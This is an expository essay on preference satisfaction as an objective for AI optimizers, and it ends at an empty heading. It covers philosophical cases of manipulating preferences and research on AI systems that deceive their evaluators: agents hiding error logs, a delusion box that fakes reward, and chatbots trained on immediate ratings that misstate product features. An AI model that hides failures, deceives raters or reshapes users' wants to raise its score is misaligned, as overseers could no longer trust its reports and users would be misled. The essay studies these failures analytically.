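# Preference satisfaction as an objective, and the incentive to change what people want

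## Two ways to satisfy a preference

Preference satisfaction is the degree to which the world matches what people want. Many economists and philosophers use it to measure how well a person's life is going. Some moral philosophers go further and hold that the right action is whichever one produces the most preference satisfaction across everyone. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have proposed it as the goal that a machine should pursue on people's behalf. But a preference can be fully satisfied either by changing the world to match what the person wants or by changing what the person wants to match the world. This hardly matters when the agent pursuing preference satisfaction is weak, but it becomes a serious problem when the agent is powerful.

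A person has a preference, or desire, when they want one state of affairs, or want it more than another. The preference is satisfied when what they prefer is actually the case, whether or not they know it. Suppose a man wants his estranged sister to recover from an illness. If she recovers, his preference is satisfied, even if he never hears about it. Felt satisfaction, by contrast, is the person's experience or belief that a preference is satisfied. The man might have it while his sister is dying, if someone has falsely told him that she recovered.

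Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that maximizes the total satisfaction of preferences. It combines a claim about welfare (people do well to the extent that they get what they want) with a claim about morality (total welfare should be as great as possible).

### Why the objective attracts

The claim about welfare has supporters well beyond utilitarianism. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a handbook survey by the philosopher Chris Heathwood, gives the claim in its simplest form, that it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to. Its main rivals are hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, and objective-list theories, on which some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. Economists came to the desire theory partly because welfare was hard to measure directly.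 In 1920, A. C. Pigou still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness, but he saw that economists could measure these only indirectly, through desires and the money people will pay to satisfy them. Later welfare economists kept only the desires. By 1977 John Harsanyi was defending "preference autonomy", the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

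Preference satisfaction is an appealing objective for anyone who has to choose one for other people, because nobody has to draw up a list of goods and defend it against those who would draw it up differently. Heathwood also takes from Peter Railton the thought that it is hard to believe a person benefits from things she doesn't care about and never will. Friendship and knowledge still count as good for nearly everyone without a list, since nearly everyone wants friends and wants to understand things. It seems the designer needs only a way to find out what people want and a way to add it up.

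Problems arise when an optimizer pursues preference satisfaction. An optimizer is any agent or trained system that searches widely for whatever scores highest on a stated objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the usual approach to building one the "standard model": people define the objective, and the machine finds the actions that achieve it. He points out that this approach is older than AI and not limited to it, since control theorists minimize cost functions and economists maximize utility or profit. The breadth of the search matters because a person trying to give a friend what he wants considers a handful of ordinary ways to do it, while an optimizer compares all the options within its power, including ones that the author of the objective never thought to rule out.

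### Changing the world, or changing the preference

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke starts from the definition of satisfaction: a preference is satisfied when the facts match it. One can therefore satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference. Preference utilitarians normally have only the first way in mind. If Ann would rather have an apple than a banana, they would give her the apple rather than make her like bananas. If Ben is starving, they would feed him rather than talk him into wanting to die. But the instruction to maximize preference satisfaction gives no reason to favour the apple over the change of taste, because only the amount of satisfaction counts.

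Zinke thinks it would go too far to add the missing restriction, so that only changes to the facts count and people's preferences are taken as given. She offers two cases. In the first, your teenage daughter longs to be the next big pop star but has a terrible voice that no singing lessons will fix. If you care about her having satisfied preferences, your only option is to change them, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport, or, as Zinke suggests, by introducing her to punk. In the second, a couple planning their honeymoon can afford only one trip and insist on going together, but he wants the sea and she wants the mountains. No change to the facts would satisfy both preferences, so if they ask you for advice, you should try to change his or hers.

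Zinke concludes from these cases that satisfaction counts whether it comes from a change in the facts or a change in the preference, a position she calls liberal preference utilitarianism. She grants that intuitions may differ, but argues that anyone who wants to hold existing preferences fixed must give a reason why they should take priority over preferences that do not exist yet. In her view, the idea that satisfaction is valuable does not by itself provide that reason.

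The cases are persuasive, though probably not only for the reason she gives. The means in both are mild. The parent only leaves paints lying about, and the couple asked for help and presumably both want to reach an agreement. If the parent instead used a drug that removed the daughter's ambition overnight, the amount of satisfaction might be the same or greater, but far fewer readers would approve, so their judgment depends on something besides the amount.

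Zinke's next example is more extreme. Her preference adjustment machine first deletes every preference a person has that the facts do not satisfy. It then creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, the person comes to want it to be even. Putting everyone in the machine would maximize total satisfaction among existing people without changing anything outside their heads. On the liberal view, people would then have a duty to enter the machine and to put everyone else in.

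Zinke reports that she is still uneasy about a version of the machine that may only redirect existing preferences, not add new ones. Derek Parfit describes a similar but milder case, in which someone supplies a harmless addictive drug each morning to satisfy the craving he has caused. Wanting nobody to tamper with your wants doesn't protect you either, because the machine can change that want first. Zinke grants that a reader who finds the machine acceptable has no problem to solve. Everyone else needs a rule that distinguishes the daughter from the machine.

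She offers one for illustration, the Preference Principle: satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. It gives the right answer in the cases of the daughter, the honeymoon and the machine, but Zinke argues that a preference utilitarian cannot justify it. If the only good is the total of satisfied preferences, there is no reason to satisfy an existing preference before a possible one that would be easier to satisfy. The obvious reasons for putting existing preferences first concern a person's autonomy, her identity, and her being the author of what she wants. Those may be good reasons, but they rest on values other than preference satisfaction, which the theory takes to be the only one. Zinke examines only this principle, and she suspects, but does not prove, that most variants would fare no better.

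The Preference Principle also has a more practical weakness for a designer, because an optimizer can make a preference impossible to satisfy. If the rule permits changing a preference that nothing can satisfy, an optimizer that stands to gain from the change has a reason to cause the impossibility. A stricter wording could forbid this, but it would again protect existing preferences for a reason that is not part of the total.

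*The Desire Machine* describes a second imaginary machine, which makes its user want everything that actually happens, and asks whether entering it would be good for the user. The paper reaches this case through ordinary changes of desire, so the problem does not depend on exotic equipment. If we judge a change by the desires a person had before it, almost every change looks like a mistake, including giving up what she wanted as a small child, because someone who stops wanting a thing stops working to bring it about. If we judge by the desires she has afterwards, a new desire to go to Mars and a new desire to take up woodworking each favour the future in which she has that desire. Feasibility breaks the tie in favour of woodworking, which is easier to satisfy. But if easier desires are better, then desires that the facts already satisfy are best of all, and this reasoning favours entering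 the machine. The paper proposes giving more weight to desires for things that are fitting to desire, and admits that this means abandoning a purely subjective account of welfare. Its conclusion about what is good for one person is much the same as Zinke's about what is right for everyone.

### When the change pays

None of this implies that an optimizer will always go for people's desires. Whether it does depends on a comparison. Suppose a desire has strength *s* per year and *T* years are left. The optimizer can make the world fit the present desire to degree *w*. After a change that takes *k* years, a new desire of the same strength would be satisfied to degree *v*. Let *C* be everything the change costs, in the same units: the satisfaction forgone during those *k* years, plus whatever else the optimizer could have done with the effort. Changing the desire then pays when

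*s* × (*v* − *w*) × (*T* − *k*) > *C*

The gain in attainable satisfaction over the time left has to exceed *C*, what the optimizer gives up to make the change. The optimizer chooses the new desire, so it can bring *v* close to its maximum by choosing something that is already the case. Talent, scarcity and other people limit *w*. More power over the world raises *w*, and where *w* is already near its maximum, changing the desire gains nothing. Greater power does not remove the incentive everywhere, because people want incompatible things. If one partner wants their honeymoon at the sea and the other wants it in the mountains, no amount of engineering can give both what they want. *C* also falls as persuasion improves. Parents and friends seldom face a low *C*, which may be why the loophole looked academic for so long.

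The worry dates back to at least May 2007, when a user called DanielLC asked on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe?" *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, a later forum post by Wei Dai, imagines a superintelligent AI programmed to maximize the sum of utilities of everyone who exists at any time in a possible history of the world. The AI might kill the people alive now and create others who are easier to please, or it might just persuade the present ones to like the universe as it is. One commenter was unworried by the persuasion, arguing that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade a human being, and that people have long advised one another to enjoy life as they find it. Another replied that if persuasion proved limited, the AI would modify people physically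 instead. In effect the two were disagreeing about *C*. The reply is more convincing for an arbitrarily capable system, but the first comment may well be right about a weaker one.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) writes that an intelligent machine might deliberately set out to modify human preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". His example is the algorithms that select content on social media, which are typically designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Such an algorithm can raise click-through by learning what each user likes and supplying it, but Russell argues that it can do better by changing users so that they become more predictable, since predictable users are easier to serve with items they will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

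The example is related to the problem but isn't an instance of it, because clicks are not preferences. The structure is the same, though, because the score depends on a state of the user's mind and the system can influence that state. The passage is weaker as evidence about real platforms. The book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but in a later paper Russell says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. The objective gives a system an incentive to influence the user's state of mind if the system can plan how to raise its score. Finding out whether any particular recommender has learned to do this requires measurement.

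The first of Russell's three principles for beneficial machines is that a machine's only goal should be to maximize the realization of human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives it reason to ask people what they want and to defer to them, but does not by itself stop it from changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell's later paper lists this among the open problems. He does not think designers can simply forbid all influence on preferences. Harsanyi's principle seems to imply that nobody should affect anyone else's preferences, but every experience a person has affects them, and a household robot would change its owner's tastes merely by being useful.

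### The Mara case

Mara, an invented person in an example with invented numbers, wants a career as a concert pianist. An optimizer has ten years in which to act. In every year Mara has at least one wish, and each wish has strength 10. The degree to which a wish is met runs from 1 (completely satisfied) through 0 to −1 (completely frustrated). Each year's score is strength times degree, and the total is the sum of the yearly scores. Performing and teaching are separate careers, and working in one scores 0 on a wish for the other because it neither satisfies nor frustrates that wish.

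The optimizer can choose among five policies.

| Policy | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HELP | Her concert career meets her wish at 0.6 for five years. Then, unprompted, she comes to want to teach, and the optimizer helps her do that at 0.8. | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| REPLACE | She gets no career. For one year her wish stands at −1 while the optimizer works on it; for the other nine she wants only what she already has. | −10 + 90 = 80 |
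| DECEIVE | She gets no career but believes throughout that she has a triumphant one. | −100 (felt: 100) |
| FREEZE | Her concert career goes as in HELP, and the optimizer prevents her from ever coming to want anything else. | 60 |
| CREATE | The optimizer neglects her and makes 1,000 simple minds, each with one fully met wish of strength 1 a year. | 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 |

Most people would presumably pick HELP for Mara. But under the plainest reading of the objective, which adds up all real satisfaction wherever it occurs, HELP comes third. CREATE scores more than a hundred times as high as HELP, and REPLACE scores 10 higher than HELP.

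The narrow margin between REPLACE and HELP illustrates the condition above. In the first year REPLACE scores 16 less than HELP (−10 against 6), and over the remaining nine it scores 26 more (90 against 64). If Mara had only five years left, the two policies would tie at 30. With twenty years, and teaching still at 0.8, REPLACE would lead by 180 to 150. If the optimizer could change her wish in a month instead of a year, REPLACE would score about 98 over the original ten years. HELP can win without a change to the rule if the help improves enough to meet her wishes at more than 0.8 on average.

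The table also makes the objective look a little better than it is, because it keeps the strength of Mara's wish at 10 throughout, which Zinke's machine would not do. If the optimizer made the new wish twice as strong, REPLACE would score 170. The scoring also relies on disputed assumptions. Heathwood notes that desire theorists mostly agree that stronger desires count for more, but agree less on whether it matters how long someone holds a desire. Heathwood also notes that some of them would not add up separate satisfactions at all, and would instead ask which whole life the person most wants to lead.

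Anyone who specifies such an objective has to make several decisions, each of which changes at least one of these totals. The total for DECEIVE depends on whether a desire counts as satisfied when it is actually fulfilled or when the person feels that it is. REPLACE keeps its total only if desires that the optimizer produced count in full, and CREATE only if beings that it produced do. Mara wants different things at the start and five years later, so to compare HELP and FREEZE the designer has to choose which of those desires set the score, and then how to judge a policy that changes the desires it is judged by.

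A designer also has to decide which desires deserve their full weight. People with poor options often learn to want little, and she might discount desires formed that way. She might exclude desires that someone manipulated a person into, or work from what the person would want with full information and clear reasoning. Any of these repairs could bring back the list of goods that preference autonomy seemed to make unnecessary, so she should check each one for that. The remaining problems are in engineering. Designers need to train a system that gains nothing by changing what people want, and to find out whether a system already in use is changing it.

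## Does satisfaction lie in the world or in the feeling?

The designer of an optimizer that maximizes satisfaction must first decide whether a preference counts as satisfied when the person feels that it is, or only when it actually is. This choice changes the ranking of Mara's options. DECEIVE scores 100 if feelings count, ahead of REPLACE at 80 and HELP at 70, but it scores −100 and comes last if the facts count. CREATE ranks far ahead of the other options either way.

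### What each reading rewards

Felt satisfaction is appealing in practice because people can report it. The classic objection is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. His experience machine gives a person any experiences she likes. She believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not only to have the experience of doing them.

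Nozick's experience machine was aimed at the view that nothing matters to us except how our lives feel from the inside. Heathwood notes that the objection does not apply to the desire theory, or at least not as straightforwardly. Someone who wants to write a novel, and only seems to write one, has not got what she wanted. A designer who scores felt satisfaction loses this defence, because her optimizer would score a convincing fake career for Mara as highly as a real one.

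Zinke's preference adjustment machine differs from Nozick's experience machine, though the two are easy to confuse. Zinke's machine changes people's desires and can leave them with true beliefs about their situation, while Nozick's leaves their desires alone and gives them false beliefs. A rule that excludes one machine may therefore allow the other.

Judging satisfaction by the facts also has an awkward consequence. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what people believe to be a fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never hears that the stranger is later cured. If satisfaction lies in the world, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible.

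Heathwood's survey covers several replies. Mark Overvold proposed excluding desires for things that could happen when the person doesn't exist. This rules out the desire about the stranger, but it also rules out a fan's desire for her team to win, and it is hard to deny that she gains something when it does. Other philosophers accept the conclusion that things do go better for Parfit.

The case may be more of a problem for a welfare theorist than for a designer. Parfit wanted the stranger to live, so a machine acting on his behalf should presumably help the stranger even if Parfit will never hear about it. The designer has a problem only if she also treats her total of satisfied preferences as a measure of how well people's lives are going.

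### Requiring both

A middle position counts a satisfied desire only when the person is aware that it is satisfied. In 1986, James Griffin discussed a similar condition, which he called the experience requirement, that what makes a person's life better must enter her experience in some way. In Heathwood's version, Parfit gains nothing from the cure because he doesn't know about it, but he would gain if he learned of it. The standard objection imagines a woman who strongly wants her husband not to have an affair. He has one that she never discovers and that never affects anything else she cares about. Many people think he has harmed her, but the awareness requirement implies that he has not.

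The affair also shows the weakness of the requirement as a guard against deception. Mara's imaginary career no longer earns DECEIVE any points, because it does not exist. But if a frustration counts against the total only when she is aware of it, DECEIVE scores 0, while an admitted failure would score −100. HELP still scores higher, at 70. But the optimizer can add concealment to other policies. If it hides the failure from Mara during the first year of REPLACE, that year scores 0 instead of −10, and the total rises from 80 to 90. Where the optimizer cannot help someone at all, hiding the failure from her scores higher than admitting it.

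A stricter version would close this gap. Let *a* be the degree to which the facts meet a desire and *b* the degree to which the person believes they do, both running from −1 to 1. The score for a year is then

strength × min(*a*, *b*)

Under this rule, making someone believe that things are better than they are gains nothing, so DECEIVE goes back to −100. The undiscovered affair counts in full as a frustration (*a* = −1, *b* = 1), and the cure that Parfit never hears of counts for nothing (*a* = 1, *b* = 0). So if the stranger dies and Parfit never learns of it, that counts as a loss for him, although a cure he never heard of would not have counted as a gain. It is hard to see how the idea of satisfaction could justify this asymmetry. A designer might accept it anyway, because she wants a rule that never rewards a false belief.

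She still needs to know *a*, and neither the plain world reading nor this mixture of the two gives her a way to find it.

### When the evidence sets the score

A system in training gets its score from ratings, clicks, sensor readings and people's reports. So even an objective written in terms of the facts is, in practice, an objective about evidence of those facts.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an especially clear version of this problem in 2011. They imagined an idealized agent with a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to turn any observation into any other. If the agent's reward arrives through those sensors, it does best by setting the box to show the maximum reward forever. An agent whose goal is a particular pattern of observations can set the box to show that pattern. An agent that aims to predict its next observation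 also does best by using the box, because it can perfectly predict observations it has programmed itself. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the one that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

When people supply the score, a system can raise it by changing what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method of tuning chatbots. In a simple version, people compare pairs of a system's outputs and pick the better one. A learning algorithm infers from these choices how much people value each outcome, and training then pushes the system towards the outcomes with the highest inferred value. Earlier analyses assumed that the evaluator sees everything that happened, but Lang and colleagues assume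 she sees only part of it. She forms a belief about the rest and compares the values she expects given that belief. If the algorithm doesn't account for this, it learns how good each course of events looks to her, and the system is trained towards whatever looks best.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and then tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. The drivers alone are worth 1. The total rises to 11 if CUDA then installs successfully and falls to −4 if it fails. The agent can suppress error messages, but the evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so doing so lowers the total by another 1. The CUDA installation works half the time. When the log shows only that the drivers were installed, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth −5),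 so she values that log at −2.

| What happens | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Average for an agent that logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average for an agent that hides them | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worse than logging them honestly but looks better to the evaluator, so training selects it. This happens even though she isn't especially gullible and thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. With these values, training would select honest logging only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. Her suspicion also hurts honest agents. If an agent installs the drivers and openly stops there, its work is worth 1, but she estimates it at −2.

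Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where each state of the world always produces the same observation. If a policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. The first is deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate the outcome by more than the truly best policy would. The second is overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to keep her from underestimating the outcome. In their second example, an agent prints a long log that the user doesn't want to read, because a sceptical user would otherwise doubt that the work was done. An optimizer under the awareness requirement could waste effort in much the same way, since it gets no credit for a success that people don't know about.

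Giving the learning algorithm exact information about what the evaluator could see helped in three of the four cases that Lang and colleagues simulated, but failed in the case with the odds in the table. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off, so the algorithm cannot learn from any number of comparisons how differently the evaluator values the two. The gap between how good the agent's behavior looks and how good it is would disappear if the evaluator knew the system's policy precisely and reasoned perfectly about it, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

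These examples are deliberately tiny, and their simulated evaluator calculates expected values, which people seldom do. Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad with real evaluators. The examples also leave out a harder case, in which the system tells people directly how things turned out. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's savings and assures her that they are growing when they aren't, which is the same as DECEIVE but with money instead of a career.

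### What a click measures

Clicks seem to avoid the problem of belief, because they record what people do rather than what they say, but they may not record the kind of desire that matters. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed to act to get it, so she must have wanted to do anything she does voluntarily. In the other sense, she is genuinely attracted to the thing and tends to look forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only satisfying desires of the second kind makes a life go better.

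Satisfying a desire and feeling satisfied can each occur without the other. Justin Gosling describes a man who longs for a walk in the country but spends the afternoon with a depressed friend, which does not appeal to him at all. Judged by his choice, he wanted the visit more. Warren Quinn imagines someone in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees switched off, though he has no interest in hearing it. He satisfies a behavioural desire each time he turns one on, but it is hard to see what he gets out of it.

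Choices can also mislead about how strong a preference is. In a case from Fred Feldman, a woman called Lois overhears museum visitors say it would be horrible to be eaten by the dinosaur on display, and she agrees. She would pay more to avoid that than for almost anything else she wants that day. But an optimizer that counted her not being eaten as an enormous satisfaction would be measuring nothing of value to her, because she knows the dinosaur cannot eat her.

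A click is voluntary, so it shows that the user wanted to click, but only in the sense in which Quinn's man wants to turn on radios. She may also be attracted to what she will find, but the click doesn't show whether she is. Desires in this behavioural sense are easy to measure, which appeals to designers of recommender systems as it did to economists. Heathwood points out that ease of measurement is no evidence that a theory of welfare is true. On his view, a platform could satisfy thousands of behavioural desires a day and do its users no good.

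Heathwood holds that someone takes pleasure in a thing when she is attracted to it and believes that she has it. The pleasure depends on the belief, whether or not the belief is true, so a designer who replaced clicks with a measure of enjoyment would be scoring felt satisfaction. She would also have to decide how far ahead to look. In Heathwood's example, a smoker who quits has intense cravings for a month and no enthusiasm for abstaining. The month really is a bad one for him, and a system that scored his attraction over that month alone would give him cigarettes.

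### Ratings after the consequences

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the system has just had a chance to shape that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which asks for the rating once the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result, and the evaluator then rates the advice. In the simulation, a chatbot that exaggerates a product's merits can still influence what the user buys, but not whether the purchase turns out to be any good.

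Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot has access to the price and eight features of each of three products, and the user has to ask it for this information. A user who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. For a suitable purchase, the score is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the user and the judge, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

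When a small model, Llama-2-7B, was trained on immediate ratings with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the user's actual score fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings gave a rating of 0.41 and an actual score of 0.18. Most of the advantage remained when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, with an actual score of 0.12. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of those available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

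Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, using chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a shopping requirement, talked to one of two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
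| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for anyone who relies on user ratings, because the first ratings were nearly the same for the chatbot that misled people and the one that did not. The study is good evidence that the timing of the rating matters. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere, since the models are small and old, the requirements were assigned, and the success of a purchase depended on a single fact. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before the second rating, so that rating could not show whether a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase.

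*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the premise about foresight. It argues that people judge an unfinished course of events by imagining how it will continue, and that their preference can reverse if they imagine a worse continuation. It proposes modeling human feedback as a comparison with the best that could have happened. That might describe evaluators more accurately, but a system that can change what they imagine would still have a reason to do so. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) is closer to the remedy of Liang and colleagues. It argues for collecting people's judgments over time, because one-off judgments can mislead when consequences come later.

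How long the evaluator should wait before judging depends on the advice. A buyer can see a television's resolution the day it arrives, but it may take years to find out whether a pianist should have kept trying. Liang and colleagues prove that, as the period they cover grows, hindsight judgments approach those of an evaluator who sees the whole future. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, a judgment made with ten steps of hindsight could still be off by about three times the gap between the best and worst reward in a single step. With fifty steps, the possible error falls to about a twentieth of that gap. In the experiments, the chatbot also could not tamper with the outcomes that the evaluator saw. An optimizer that could forge this later evidence would again be able to score well by faking what the evaluator sees, as with a delusion box.

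A person who looks back judges by the desires she has when she looks back, even if she has true evidence and unlimited patience. The proof by Liang and colleagues holds the user's preferences fixed, and the participants kept the shopping requirement they were given. But REPLACE changes Mara's preferences, so after the ten years she could review every fact about what happened, including what the optimizer did to her, and still truthfully report that she has everything she wants. Scoring satisfaction by the state of the world rules out DECEIVE, but it still ranks REPLACE and CREATE above HELP.

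## Should newly created desires count?

REPLACE outscores HELP because, for nine of the ten years, Mara has a desire that the optimizer gave her. A designer who finds this absurd could stop counting desires that the optimizer creates. But people pick up new desires all their lives, many of them from other people, and most of these desires seem worth satisfying. The designer needs a reason to ignore Mara's new desire that doesn't also apply to a taste for music learned from a friend.

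### The addictive drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how a desire theory should combine a lifetime's desires into one judgment of how well that life goes. He calls a theory summative if it adds the desires up, as Mara's scores do, and uses the addictive drug as a counterexample to such theories.

Parfit imagines telling someone who accepts a summative theory that he is about to improve her life by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is not unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour, and he will supply all the drug she needs. The doses give her no pleasure, and the rest of her day is the same as before. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, expects that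 most people would refuse the offer and would wish to be rid of the addiction if they had it. A summative theory counts that wish, but the cravings are stronger and outweigh it.

An optimizer could do the same to Mara without taking anything away from her. Suppose it helps her as in HELP but also gives her a craving of strength 10 a year, which it always meets. The total rises from 70 to 170. If she minds being addicted throughout, with a strength of 2, the total falls only to 150.

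Parfit's solution was to count only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict would prefer a life without the drug, and her morning cravings do not count separately because she already considered them in forming that preference. Counting only global preferences also prevents a life from ranking higher just because it contains many small satisfactions. Parfit compares fifty years of great happiness and achievement with an indefinitely long life that contains a few small pleasures a day. If the second life is long enough, its sum is higher, but he would prefer the first.

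Heathwood defends the sum in both cases. He points out that a hundred years at about 95 per cent of the quality seems better than the fifty years, and that doubling the length again for another small loss seems better still. Enough of these steps lead to the drab life, so someone who prefers the fifty years but accepts each step should change her mind and prefer the drab life. He also doubts that anyone could strongly want a dose of the drug, know she was getting it, go on wanting it while she got it, and feel no pleasure. If the doses are pleasant and harmless, the drug is much like the morning coffee that a friend taught her to love. She may wish she didn't crave the drug, but he sees no reason why that wish should override her stronger daily desires for it.

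The coffee comparison weakens the drug example as evidence that creating and satisfying a new desire never benefits anyone. But it is less reassuring about an optimizer, which would keep adding cravings as long as they raised total preference satisfaction more than anything else it could do with the same effort.

Parfit's solution has two weaknesses. Heathwood notes that the word "global" is hard to pin down, since the addict could also consider a single morning's injection as a whole. The solution also relies on the addict continuing to wish she were not addicted. The drug in the story changes what she wants each morning but not her view of her life, which a more thorough drug would also change.

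### Changing the view of the whole life

The philosopher Richard Arneson described such a drug in 2006. He imagines being married, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. Before taking the pill, he would presumably prefer his present life as a whole. Afterwards he could prefer the new one just as sincerely, so a designer would need something other than the idea of a global preference to decide which of the two preferences to use.

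John Rawls objected in 1982 to the picture of people behind this kind of comparison. He called such people "bare persons", who are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and would abandon their attachments and loyalties for a life with more satisfaction overall. Bare persons would take the pill willingly, but an optimizer that adds up satisfaction would also give it to people who objected, if their objections were weaker than the gain.

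Heathwood has a similar case, the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now, and a drug that gradually makes you want them and stop missing the old ones. Heathwood would turn the offer down, even though he believes the new life would be better for him because it would satisfy far more of the desires he would have while living it. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, but he leaves open what makes it rational. A theory of welfare doesn't have to settle that question, but an optimizer scored on welfare would hand out the drug. A designer who agrees with Heathwood about welfare therefore has to build in something else to prevent this.

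People's ordinary desires may already count against changing what they want. The philosopher Dale Dorsey imagines Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one last set of tests to pass. She could instead take a pill that makes her want to remain a pilot. If the two desires are equally strong, satisfying either one adds the same amount to her total desire satisfaction, but Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be a mistake. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) replies that this total leaves out other desires Faith very probably has, such as a desire to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, or not to change her mind by artificial means.

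In Yu's example, Faith wants to be an astronaut with strength 5 and wants to keep that ambition with strength 3. Becoming an astronaut scores 8. The pill scores 5 for the new desire minus 3 for her desire to keep her ambition, for a total of 2. If the pill also gives her a desire of strength 3 to lose her old ambition, it scores 5, which is still less than 8. If that added desire has strength 6, the pill scores 8 and ties. Yu accepts the tie as a small drawback, which it may well be for a theory about human choices. But if an optimizer could set the strength of the added desire, nothing would limit it to 6. At strength 9, the pill would win by 11 to 8.

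### Satisfying desires without producing them

The political philosopher Brian Barry answered Rawls in 1989. Rawls's charge assumes that a life should contain as much satisfaction as possible, but Barry thought it more plausible that it is good for people to get the things they actually want. Someone who agrees with Barry can hold a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy existing preferences but not good in itself to create new satisfied ones. Some philosophers similarly favour making existing people happy but are neutral about creating more happy people.

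To apply such a view, the designer separates existing desires from those an action would create. She then scores the action by how well it serves the existing desires and gives it no credit for satisfying the new ones. An action can still get credit for creating a desire that helps to satisfy an existing one. If Mara already wants to be a pianist, for example, an action that led her to enjoy practising scales would get credit for helping her become one. Once a new desire has formed, it counts as an existing one in later decisions. Otherwise the view would be hard to believe, because if a hypnotist makes someone want a book, she does gain something when a friend then gives it to her.

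Part of the attraction of a preference-affecting view is that an unsatisfied desire seems to give a person a reason to change the world, whereas a belief that doesn't match the facts is one she should change. Getting her to want what she already has can look like cheating, and it can leave her with a life her present self would find alien. These considerations support the view, but they do not settle which desires count as already existing.

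The strictest answer counts only the desires a person has now. It excludes the drug, Arneson's pill and the Brand-New Life. It also gives a young man no reason to save for an old age he doesn't yet care about, and it gives little weight to a baby's future, because a baby has hardly any desires about it.

Another answer also counts future desires, as long as they will exist whatever the agent does. This includes the old man's wish for a decent income, which will presumably arise whether or not the young man saves, but excludes Faith's wish to remain a pilot, which arises only if she takes the pill. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change ...*, attributes a rule of this kind to Dorsey, on which something gives a person a reason to act only if she wants it at some time whether or not she acts. Dorsey applies the rule to reasons for action and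 not to welfare, and he grants that the pill would leave Faith just as well off.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that a frustrated desire is bad for a person, but that a satisfied one is never better than not having the desire, regardless of when the desire exists. Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which each new desire is recorded as a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt. On this view, the addictive drug does the addict no good. But the view also implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having existed, and that a life with a single frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepts this, but few others do.

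### Where wants come from

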